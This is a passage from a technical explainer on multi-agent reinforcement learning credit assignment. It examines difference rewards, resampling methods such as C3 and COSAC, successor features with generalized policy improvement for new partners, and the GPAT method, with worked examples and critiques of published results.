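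Here $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the margins during training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The tanh function keeps $r$ between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ (set to 1) controls how quickly it approaches those limits. The last step comes from GRPO, a widely used training method, and scores each of the $N$ attempts at a problem against the others.

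The last step also undoes much of the subtraction. Suppose the team gets a problem right in all four attempts, while the lone Solver gets it right in two. With $\mu_\Delta=0.1$ and $\sigma_\Delta=0.5$, the Thinker's four messages receive these signals:

| Attempt | Team | Solver alone | $\Delta$ | $z$ | $r$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −1 |
| 2 | right | right | 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −1 |
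| 3 | right | wrong | 1 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | right | wrong | 1 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 1 |

All four messages led to a right answer, but training makes two of them less likely. The lone Solver never saw the messages, so the pairing of solo attempts with messages is random. Averaging the solo scores for each problem would remove this noise. But the team's reward is either 0 or 1, so the last step would then give the Thinker the same signal as the shared reward.

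A proof for CCPO shows that subtracting the solo score leaves the expected update unbiased and can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing. But GRPO with a shared reward already subtracts the group's average, so the proof does not show that CCPO is less noisy than that method.

The Solver's signal differs more from the shared reward. Removing the Solver would leave no final answer, so CCPO trains the Solver on a weighted mix of the normalised team and solo scores. It gives the team score more weight when the Thinker has helped in the past. CCPO's gains may therefore come partly from how it trains the Solver.

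In the main experiment, the teams trained on 7,500 competition problems with either a shared reward or CCPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with the shared reward first and CCPO second:

| Model for both agents | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 | – |
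| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3 4B base | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 | 13.3 → 6.7 |

The evidence for CCPO is mildly positive at best. CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but most differences are small. Its largest gain on MATH500 is 11 of 500 problems, and the swings on AMC23 come from a test of only 40 problems. Each result is from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward. With a different optimiser, a team of Olmo 3 7B models scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward.

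### When the remaining agents have to compensate

Deleting a message also changes the other agents' input. Suppose three agents each describe part of an X-ray, and a fourth combines their descriptions into a report that scores 0.8. Without the description of the left lung, one combining agent might treat the lung as healthy and still score 0.7. Another that has never been given a prompt with a missing part might write a confused report that scores 0.3. The left-lung agent would then get a credit of 0.1 in the first team and 0.5 in the second for the same description.

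Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, tested difference rewards on a team of four language models. Three agents described the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and an integrating agent wrote the final report. All four started from MedGemma-4B, a medical model, and trained together with separate parameters. The team reward was the sum of two measures of clinical accuracy and one of how closely the wording matched a real report.

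In the version with difference rewards, the integrating agent rewrote the report without one region's description, and that region's agent received the drop in reward. The integrating agent kept the team reward. These are the scores on two collections of X-rays, where higher is better:

| Test set and measure | One agent, trained | Four agents, shared reward | Four agents, difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
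| MIMIC-CXR: findings and their relations (RadGraph) | 0.299 | 0.316 | 0.292 |
| MIMIC-CXR: 14 types of finding (CheXbert) | 0.502 | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| MIMIC-CXR: correctness judged by a language model (GREEN) | 0.377 | 0.398 | 0.369 |
| IU X-ray: RadGraph | 0.358 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| IU X-ray: CheXbert | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| IU X-ray: GREEN | 0.629 | 0.659 | 0.614 |

The shared reward gave better results than the difference reward on all six measures. With the difference reward, the four agents did worse than a single trained agent on five of them. Baba and colleagues attribute this partly to the rewritten reports, which the integrating agent produces from a context it never meets in normal use. The difference then measures its ability to compensate for the missing agent as well as that agent's contribution. In another of their results, putting untrained copies of MedGemma into the four-agent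 workflow lowered the CheXbert score on MIMIC-CXR from 0.523 to 0.309, which shows how much an unfamiliar role can hurt performance.

However, compensation does not by itself make a worse description rank above a better one. The rewritten report doesn't depend on what the removed agent wrote, so the one-step alignment proof still applies. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that deletion shifts the credit of every alternative message at one point in a run by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. More replays cannot remove this shift.

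The shift matters when a designer compares credit between agents or between problems. In the radiology system, it would cancel if training compared difference rewards only between reports on the same X-ray. How well the integrating agent handled the deletion would still vary between attempts, and this noise is a likely reason for the poor results. The system also used a simple form of difference reward, with one deletion per agent, so the result does not rule out that a better version would work.

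Chen and colleagues measured the shift on 150 mathematics problems, in a chain where a Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor writes a solution and a Verifier checks it. They deleted the plan and compared the success rate with the average over four sampled plans. In the 52 problems where the plan had the most influence on the answer and the sampled plans differed in value, deletion lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from an 8-point improvement to a 19-point loss across the middle half of these problems. Some of this spread is sampling noise, since each estimate used few runs. Replacing the plan with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

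### Resampling the message

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, keeps the agent in place and asks it for other messages. At a given point in the run, the agent writes $n$ alternatives from the same prompt. The rest of the team finishes the run one or more times from each, which gives message $j$ an average reward $\hat Q_j$. If every message gets the same number of continuations, its credit is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

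The other alternatives come from the same policy, so their average result is an unbiased estimate of the expected result of the agent's messages. The later agents read ordinary messages throughout, so they never have to handle a missing one.

In training, C3 samples two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan. Suppose three solutions are right under plan A and one under plan B. Plan A's credit is its success rate minus plan B's, $0.75-0.25=0.5$, and plan B's credit is −0.5. Each solution's credit is its score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the average score of the other three solutions that follow the same plan. A right solution under plan A earns $1-2/3\approx0.33$, and the wrong one earns $0-1=-1$. Sampling the two plans and eight solutions takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs of a two-agent team would take 16.

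The credit is still noisy. If the plans' true success rates are 75% and 25%, each result has a variance of 0.1875, so the difference between two averages of four has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1875}{4}+\frac{0.1875}{4}}\approx0.31$$

This noise doesn't depend directly on the number of agents, but the signal can be much weaker in a long chain. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and compared the rankings of the messages based on each half. The average rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents but 0.01 with ten. In the longer chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so it hardly matters which version it writes. An unbiased estimate of such a small effect is of little use without many more replays.

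Chen and colleagues trained two-agent teams of Qwen3-4B with C3, MAPPO (which uses a learned critic), or MAGRPO (which gives every message in a run the same GRPO score). With messages limited to 512 tokens, teams trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, averaged over five training runs. The methods performed almost equally well on two easier tests.

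C3's lead was much smaller when messages could be four times as long. The untrained team solved 88.5% of MATH500, and training raised this to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with MAPPO. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. Much of C3's large gain under the short limit may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting, because the solutions shared their plans.

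### Estimating the effect on later agents

Every C3 continuation needs a new reward, which is cheap if a program can check the answer but expensive if the reward comes from a robot or a human judge. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate the same kind of credit without extra rewards. Their method is for teams that act in a fixed order, where each agent sees the earlier actions. Agent $k$'s credit is the change in the expected reward when its action becomes known:

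$$A_k=\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

The later agents react to $a_k$ in the first term, and to the agent's usual range of actions in the second. This extends Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, which holds the other agents' actions fixed. The whole team's credits add up to the expected reward for the actions taken minus the average reward, because the intermediate terms cancel. They therefore do not count the same success twice, as the credits of the two agents lifting a box do.

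COSAC first fits a model of the reward to the runs already collected. The simplest version adds up a separate value for each agent's action, $\hat f(\mathbf a)=\sum_k\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$. COSAC then samples how the later agents would respond and scores those responses with the fitted model.

For example, a planner chooses between designs A and B with equal probability. Design A is itself worth 0.1 and B is worth 0. A programmer then writes working code, worth 1, with probability 0.8 after A and 0.3 after B. The planner's credit for choosing A has two parts:

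$$\underbrace{0.1-0.05}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{0.8-0.55}_{\text{through the programmer}}=0.30$$

If we held the programmer's action fixed, the planner would receive only 0.05.

Adding separate values fails when the reward depends on a combination of actions. Deshmukh and colleagues show this with an XOR game, in which two agents each choose one of four numbers. The team earns 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd, plus random noise. To represent this, a sum of separate values would need

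$$\varphi_1(0)+\varphi_2(0)=1,\quad \varphi_1(1)+\varphi_2(1)=1,\quad \varphi_1(0)+\varphi_2(1)=-1,\quad \varphi_1(1)+\varphi_2(0)=-1$$

The first two equations add up to 2 and the last two to −2, but both pairs contain the same four values, so no solution exists.

Deshmukh and colleagues therefore added a term for each of the 16 pairs of actions. The $R^2$ of the fitted reward on new data rose from 0.184 to 0.643, and the average squared error in the second agent's credit fell from 1.742 to 0.643. Normalised regret, which is how far the team's reward stayed below the best possible during training, fell from 0.144 to 0.084, compared with 0.104 for MAGRPO. In a version of the game without interactions, the extra terms raised regret from 0.160 to 0.183, because the model had more values to learn from the same data.

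Free text has no short list of actions, so COSAC has to sort messages into groups and treat each group as one action. In a programming test, it sorted each agent's messages into at most eight groups by similarity of meaning. Teams of four small Qwen3 models trained on ten tasks, and their reward during training averaged 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MAGRPO. One task, converting degrees to radians, produced 81% of this gain. On the other nine, COSAC did better on three, worse on four and equally well on two. COSAC's learning rate was also four times MAGRPO's, to make up for its smaller credits. In both this test and a similar one with ten science questions, the teams were scored on the tasks they trained on, so the results show faster learning rather than better performance on new problems.

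C3 did worse than COSAC in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, where every method used about the same number of reward evaluations. On the science questions, this limited C3 to two full runs per update, while the other methods had eight. The comparison favors COSAC because it doesn't count the text COSAC has to generate for its imagined continuations. When generating text takes more compute than checking the answer, as in most mathematics problems, using fewer reward evaluations brings little benefit.

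### Choosing between deletion, replacement and resampling

The right comparison depends on what the designer wants to know:

| Change to the message | What the credit measures | What later agents read | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Whether the team needs the agent | A prompt with a gap | One continuation per agent |
| Replace it with a fixed message | How much better the real message is than the replacement | A normal prompt, if the replacement resembles a real message | One continuation per agent |
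| Resample it | How much better the message is than the agent's usual ones | A normal prompt | Several messages, each with one or more continuations |

For training, resampling is usually the safest choice because the later agents stay in familiar situations. But it cannot reveal a useless agent, because an agent's messages all get zero credit if they are equally good or equally bad.

A fixed replacement takes less computation, but an empty placeholder is unlikely to help, since Chen and colleagues found no difference between a placeholder and deletion. A realistic default should disturb the other agents less. In the radiology system, the default could be "The left lung is clear." The left-lung agent would then get credit for improving on the assumption that nothing is wrong.

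Deleting an agent is the right way to test whether to keep it, provided the others have been trained to work without it. CCPO comes close to meeting this condition, because the Solver's training signal includes how well it answers alone. Removing the Thinker from three trained CCPO teams lowered their MATH500 scores from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0%, and from 77.6% to 76.0%. A designer can weigh those few points against the cost of running a second model on every problem.

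## Why values learned on the team reward mislead with new partners

The teams in the earlier sections kept the same members during and after training. In this section, a learner has trained with several source teams in turn and kept the policy it learned with each one, along with that policy's action values. It then joins a new team and must choose which of its policies to follow, with no time to learn. The only action values it has were learned with its old partners.

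### Two parts of one value

Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the action value of the learner's policy $k$ alongside source team $k$, based on the team reward. Every team reward is the learner's difference reward plus the comparison term, $r_t = D_t + b_t$, so the value splits in the same way:

$$Q_k(s,a)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t D_t\Big]}_{\text{own part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t b_t\Big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

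$\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over everything that can happen with source team $k$. If the comparison action is standing still, the own part is the value of what the learner's actions add at each step, and the remainder is the value of what the team would collect at each step if the learner stood still at that step. Choosing a different comparison action changes how the total is split between the two parts, but not the total itself.

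The remainder can be large even if the learner does nothing. A learner that stands in a corner for a whole episode has an own part of 0, and its remainder is everything its partners collect. With good partners, standing in the corner gets a high value. (The learner can influence the remainder too, for example by opening a door for a teammate.)

Both parts are averages over futures with the source team, so new partners can make both of them wrong.

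### Three orange and three yellow objects

Suppose the learner has two policies for a grid of red, orange and yellow objects, each worth 1. Policy 1 collects red objects, and the learner trained it with a partner that took orange and yellow. Policy 2 collects orange objects, and its source partner took red and yellow. In the current state the red objects are gone, and 3 orange and 3 yellow objects remain. The new partner takes only yellow. Without discounting, the values are:

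| Policy and partner | Own part | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 with its source partner | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy 2 with its source partner | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Policy 1 with the new partner | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy 2 with the new partner | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The learner estimates the value of both policies at 6, so its estimates give it no reason to prefer policy 2, which earns twice as much with the new partner. The estimate for policy 1 is too high by 3 because it includes the orange objects that the old partner would have collected and the new one leaves behind.

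The errors do not cancel when the learner compares its two value estimates, because each estimate includes a different past partner's contribution to the team reward. The difference between the estimates therefore partly reflects the difference between those partners' contributions.

With discounting, the wrong policy can even look better. Let $\gamma=0.95$, and suppose policy 1's source partner would collect the yellow objects at steps 1, 3 and 5 and the orange ones at steps 7, 9 and 11. The learner is far from the orange objects and would reach them at steps 10, 12 and 14. Policy 2's source partner and the new partner both collect yellow objects at steps 1, 3 and 5.

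| | Value with the source partner | Value with the new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 4.48 | 2.58 |
| Policy 2 | 4.21 | 4.21 |

The learner now follows policy 1 and loses 1.63, because its old partner would have cleared the grid sooner than the learner could.

The example simplifies a foraging experiment by Nigam and colleagues. In one state they show, the red objects are gone, but a learner that uses team-reward values fails to switch to its orange policy because its values for the red policy are based on the partner collecting everything else. The learner also overrates positions near yellow objects, which the new partner is going to collect.

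In that experiment, the partners in the two source teams collected an average of 9.4 and 9.8 objects per episode, while the learner collected 5.6 and 5.2. The partners therefore collected nearly two thirds of the source teams' objects. The new partner collected only 5.0, about half as many as the source partners, even alongside a learner that had trained with it.

The own part can be wrong too. Suppose a new partner takes only orange and reaches two of the three orange objects before the learner does. Policy 2's own part falls from 3 to 1, and the team collects 3 objects whichever policy the learner follows. A learner that relies on the old own parts of 0 and 3 would still choose policy 2, which no longer has any advantage. The old own part can also be too low, because a learner that collected little beside a quick partner may collect much more beside a slow one. In jobs that need two agents,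 such as lifting a box, the own part depends entirely on the partner.

### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to reuse a library of policies when the reward changes. Nigam and colleagues build on this method, but a change of partners causes a problem that a change of reward does not.

The method describes the reward as a weighted count of events:

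$$r(s,a,s') = \boldsymbol\phi(s,a,s')^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

The vector $\boldsymbol\phi$ lists the events in one step, and $\mathbf{w}$ gives the reward for each kind of event. In the foraging task, $\boldsymbol\phi$ counts the red, orange and yellow objects that either agent collects, and $\mathbf{w}=(1,1,1)$. Any reward function fits this form, because one of the "events" can be the reward itself. But the method is most useful when the same events matter in many tasks.

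Putting this into the definition of the action value gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\boldsymbol\phi_t\Big]^{\top}\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

The vector $\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}$ holds the successor features, the expected discounted number of each event under policy $\pi$. They generalise the successor representation, with which Peter Dayan in 1993 predicted how often an agent would visit each state. Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as action values, with events in place of rewards:

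$$\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\boldsymbol\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

An agent can therefore learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods. If orange objects later become worth 2 and yellow ones worth nothing, the agent multiplies the same $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi$ by $(1,2,0)$ and immediately gets the policy's new value. If the agent isn't told the new weights, it can estimate them by regressing the rewards it receives on the events it sees.

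This shortcut fails when the partner changes. In the undiscounted example, the successor features are $(0,3,3)$ for both policies, because they count the objects collected regardless of who collects them. With the new partner, the correct vectors are $(0,0,3)$ for policy 1 and $(0,3,3)$ for policy 2. No new choice of $\mathbf{w}$ can correct the values, because identical successor features give identical values under any shared weights, but the true totals are 3 and 6.

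Changing the reward alters only $\mathbf{w}$, whereas changing a partner alters only $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi$, which is much harder to learn. Nigam and colleagues point out that re-evaluating every policy with the new team would take many steps of interaction, which zero-shot coordination does not allow. Their method, GPAT, instead fits separate weights for each source team, which could still distinguish the two policies.

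### Generalized policy improvement and its guarantee

With values for a whole library of policies, an agent need not commit to one policy for an entire episode. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) looks up the values again in every state and takes the action with the highest value under any policy:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Suppose 3 red objects are still on the grid as well, and the new partner takes only yellow. With policy 1 alone, the team would collect 6 objects, 3 red and 3 yellow, and with policy 2 alone it would also collect 6. With GPI, correct values and a slight discount, the team collects all 9, because once the learner has collected one colour, the other policy has the higher value and the learner switches to it. With values from the source teams, policies 1 and 2 have equal values once the red objects are gone, so the learner may never switch.

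Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI with correct values does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. It does strictly better if no single policy is best everywhere. They also cover the case where the estimates $\tilde Q^{\pi_i}$ are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, state and action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

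The loss term is the sum of the losses from bad choices at each step. At one step, the estimate for the chosen action may be $\varepsilon$ too high and the estimate for the best alternative $\varepsilon$ too low, so the agent can lose up to $2\varepsilon$. It can make the same mistake at every later step, with the loss discounted by another factor of $\gamma$ each time, so the total is at most $2\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

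At $\gamma=0.95$, the bound allows a loss of up to 40 times the error. In Nigam and colleagues' foraging task, a learner that trained with the new partner earned a return of about 8, so an error of 0.2, a fifth of a single object, already allows a loss as large as that whole return. In the discounted example above, policy 1's value was wrong by 1.90, which allows a loss of 76, while the actual loss was 1.63. The bound holds, but it is too loose to be useful to the learner.

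Barreto and colleagues have a second theorem, which compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new task. If $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the reward weights for which the agent learned policy $j$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of the event vector, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

An agent that has solved a similar task should thus do well on the new one. For a learner with new partners, the first term is zero, since every object is worth as much as before. But the theorem assumes that the dynamics have not changed, and new partners change them, so the zero term does not show that the old policies are nearly optimal. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the guarantee to rewards that are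 not weighted sums of the chosen events, but still requires the same dynamics in every task.

The approach works well under that condition. In the 2016 navigation experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Successor features with GPI earned more than twice the average return of an earlier policy-reuse method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

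### Bounds for changed dynamics

Two groups have since extended the guarantee to environments with different dynamics. Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) did so first, in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*. Their bound multiplies the difference in next-state probabilities by differences in value between the two environments. A change that doesn't affect value, such as a partner taking another route to the same objects in the same time, therefore adds little to the bound. However, their method treats the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and corrects them with data from the new environment. In their experiments, the agent had 1,000 steps to adapt to the new environment, while a zero-shot learner has none.

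The second bound dates from September 2026. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, write that they know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for changes in both rewards and dynamics, which overlooks the 2021 result. Their contribution is a bound in which the mismatch in dynamics appears as a separate number. They assume that the reward is linear, as above, and that the transition probabilities are linear too:

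$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\boldsymbol\eta(s,a,s')^{\top}\mathbf{u}$$

All environments share the transition features $\boldsymbol\eta$. Each has its own weights $\mathbf{u}$, which are non-negative and add up to 1. For library task $j$ with weights $\mathbf{u}_j$, the mismatch is

$$\kappa_j=\min\big(2,\;L\,\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}_j\rVert\big),\qquad L=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\lVert\boldsymbol\eta(s,a,s')\rVert$$

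In every state and for every action, $\kappa_j$ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities. That sum is 0 if the environments respond identically, and 2 if they never lead to the same next state. The shortfall of GPI from the best possible policy is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\Big(\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+\frac{\kappa_j}{1-\gamma}\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert\Big)+\frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_j\kappa_j+\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\rho\right)$$

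where $\rho$ is the largest error in the learned features. If every $\kappa_j$ is zero, this reduces to the earlier bound for changed rewards.

For new partners, the reward weights stay the same, so $\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert=0$. Suppose also that learning is perfect ($\rho=0$) and that $\phi_{\max}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert=1$, which keeps the reward at each step to at most 1. At $\gamma=0.95$, the bound becomes

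$$800\,\min_j\kappa_j+15{,}200\,\max_j\kappa_j$$

### Partners as dynamics

The linearity assumption has a natural meaning for partners. Suppose there are a few basic partner behaviours, and a given partner follows behaviour $m$ with probability $u_m$ at each step. If $\tilde p_m$ is the learner's dynamics with a partner that always follows behaviour $m$, then

$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_m u_m\,\tilde p_m(s'\mid s,a)$$

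This is exactly the required form, but it covers only a narrow family of partners. The new partner in the example goes only for yellow objects, while one source partner also goes for orange and the other also goes for red. Any random mixture of the two source partners' behaviours would sometimes pursue red or orange, so none can reproduce the new partner's. A designer can always satisfy the assumption by giving every possible transition its own feature, as Nikulski and colleagues note for finite problems, but then knowledge of one partner does not help with the next.

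Even inside the family, the bound is too loose to guarantee that a learner will do well with a partner that differs noticeably from its old ones. If the library has one policy, and a new partner behaves like the source partner 99% of the time but otherwise does something that leads to a different state, then $\kappa$ is at least 0.02 and the bound is at least 320, while the highest possible return is 20. If both partners are deterministic and lead to different next states in even one situation, $\kappa$ reaches its cap of 2 and the bound is 32,000. These are worst cases, and the true loss may be small.

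The bound's first mismatch term is small if at least one source team resembles the new team, but the second is small only if all of them do, because any policy in the library can determine the next action if its value is too high. Adding a policy from a very different team can therefore loosen the guarantee. This is another problem for ad hoc teamwork, where a designer who expects unfamiliar partners wants a varied library, even though variety makes a badly inflated value more likely.

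Robust successor features also require knowledge of the new dynamics. The method estimates a policy's value by using the new weights $\mathbf{u}$ for the first step and the old dynamics afterwards, and the second mismatch term accounts for the resulting error. In a zero-shot team, the learner isn't given its partner's $\mathbf{u}$.

Nikulski and colleagues tested robust successor features on a three-by-four grid where each move had some probability of slipping sideways. They trained agents at two slip probabilities and two step costs, then tested them on many new combinations, giving them the true parameters. Robust successor features chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a method trained on the same four environments without a representation of the dynamics. That method's values were most accurate near the average of its training slip probabilities,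 so it had learned a compromise that suited neither extreme. A learner that trains one policy with a variety of partners risks learning a similar compromise.

Large value errors do not always lead to poor action choices. In the same experiment, the version trained with varied slip probabilities but a single step cost had the largest value errors of the four methods, yet it chose the best action 91.3% of the time, the second-highest rate. Many of its errors evidently did not change which action ranked first.

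The proof offers some support for using difference rewards. One of its steps shows that carrying a policy's value over unchanged to new dynamics causes an error of at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest possible reward per step. In a team of ten foragers, the team reward can be as high as 10 in one step, but one agent's difference reward is at most 1. If the learner can read its difference reward from the change of state, the error bound for its own part of the value is a tenth of the bound for the whole value. With two agents, it is half. This fits Nigam and colleagues' hypothesis that values based on the learner's own contribution degrade less. It does not prove that the learner will choose better, because the rest of the value can also differ between policies.

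### Hidden gifts

In the cases so far, the partner changed once, between training and use. If the partner is also learning, it changes throughout training, and a value that depends on its behaviour can go out of date before the learner has finished estimating it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, introduces a small task with this difficulty, called the Manitokan task. It is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

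Two agents share a grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1.0 when both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it so that the other can pick it up. Dropping the key is called the "hidden gift" because each agent sees only the nine cells around it and, when it finds the key, cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it. An episode lasts at most 150 steps.

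The value of dropping the key depends on how often the partner uses it. Ignoring discounting, if the partner goes on to open its door 5% of the time, dropping the key is worth 0.05 to the giver. If the partner later learns to open the door 90% of the time, dropping the key is worth 0.9. But the giver may stop dropping the key before then, and without the key the partner can't learn to use it. One-step difference rewards would not help, for the same reason they don't help when an agent opens a door for a teammate.

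Malenfant and Richards trained each of nine algorithms ten times. Four were COMA, MAPPO, IPPO (a version of MAPPO with separate critics), and a plain policy-gradient method similar to REINFORCE. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN learn a team value by combining a value for each agent. MAVEN adds better exploration, and SAF lets agents communicate through a learned channel. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random.

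In their preprint, Malenfant and Richards (2025) report that the agents failed in different ways. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping the key altogether. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors but then mostly kept the key. COMA agents still dropped it occasionally but gained nothing from it, which Malenfant and Richards attribute to the counterfactual comparison making the training loss excessively negative.

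Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. When told their own last action, the plain policy-gradient agents opened both doors far more often than chance, although their success rates varied widely. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the same information.

To stabilise learning, Malenfant and Richards add a correction to the policy gradient. For agent $j$ with partner $i$, the corrected update is

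$$\nabla_{\theta^j}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid o^j)\,Q(o^j,a^j)+\Psi^j\,\nabla_{\theta^j}\nabla_{\theta^i}J_c(\theta^i)\Big]$$

Here $o^j$ is what agent $j$ observes, $J_c$ is the expected collective reward, and $\Psi^j$ is a scale factor that depends on the agent's action probabilities. The second derivative measures how changing one agent's policy changes the direction in which the other's policy should move to increase the collective reward. A simpler version, called self-correction, replaces the partner's parameters with the agent's own, so the agent doesn't need access to its partner's policy.

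Over 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without a correction, but self-correction gave the most consistent results. It also gave steadier learning than two versions of LOLA, an older method in which each agent needs its partner's policy to anticipate how the partner will learn. The experiments support the correction better than its derivation does, because the 2025 and 2026 versions of the theorem define $\Psi$ differently. Self-correction also requires a reward with separate individual and collective parts, which a single team reward lacks.

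The study is indirect evidence about new partners, because no agent met a stranger and the partner's changing policy was only one of several difficulties. Part of the problem was memory, since the simplest agents began to succeed once they knew their own last action. Malenfant and Richards don't settle why the methods related to MAPPO kept failing, but suggest that the limit these methods place on each policy update may be the cause. Still, most of the agents never managed to adjust their values to one changing partner, even over thousands of episodes. A learner in a new team has to act on its old values from the first step, before it has had any chance to adjust them.

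## Re-evaluating a library of policies with difference rewards

The most direct way to correct the learner's values is to estimate them again with the new team. *Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) took this approach. For each policy in its library, the learner spent 300 episodes with its new partner updating that policy's successor features, then ran GPI. The updated values were for the new team, so the guarantee for GPI applied. Results got worse with fewer episodes.

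The group's later method, GPAT, needs no episodes with the new team. Nigam and colleagues presented it at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in May 2026. The learner keeps its old policies and experience, but values each policy by its own part and drops the remainder.

### The procedure

1. Train the learner with each source team in turn, using the ordinary team reward, and keep the resulting policy $\pi_k$.
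2. Have the learner follow each finished policy with the same source team, and compute its difference reward at every step. Use these rewards to estimate $Q^D_k(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of difference rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_k$.
3. With the new team, take in every state the action with the highest such value under any policy:

$$a\in\arg\max_{b}\,\max_k\,Q^D_k(s,b)$$

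The team reward still determines what each policy does. Difference rewards only affect how the learner chooses among actions in step 3.

Many earlier methods for ad hoc teamwork observe the new partner, infer its type, and then follow the policy that suits that type. In GPAT, the learner doesn't infer a type. At each step it compares one number for each combination of policy and move, which makes eight numbers for two policies and four possible moves. It can switch policies as often as the state changes.

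For the comparison in step 2, Nigam and colleagues use the uniform average over the learner's actions. Averaging over the learner's own policy would make every difference reward zero, because the finished policies are deterministic. In their foraging example, the learner collects an object that only one of its four moves would have reached. The average reward over the four moves is 0.25, so the difference reward is $1-0.25=0.75$. When the partner collects the object, the team gets 1 whichever way the learner moves, so the difference reward is $1-1=0$.

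The formula in the paper does not match this arithmetic, and implementing it literally fails in the foraging task. The formula uses the reward $r(s,\mathbf a,s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, and keeps the same $s'$ in both terms while changing the learner's action. The foraging reward counts the objects that disappeared between $s$ and $s'$, so with both states fixed it is the same for every action, and the difference is always zero. Getting the 0.75 in the example requires recomputing the outcome of each alternative move. This is easy on a grid, because the learner collects whatever is on the cell it enters. When outcomes involve chance or complicated physics, it requires a simulator or a learned reward model.

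### Fitting one weight per event

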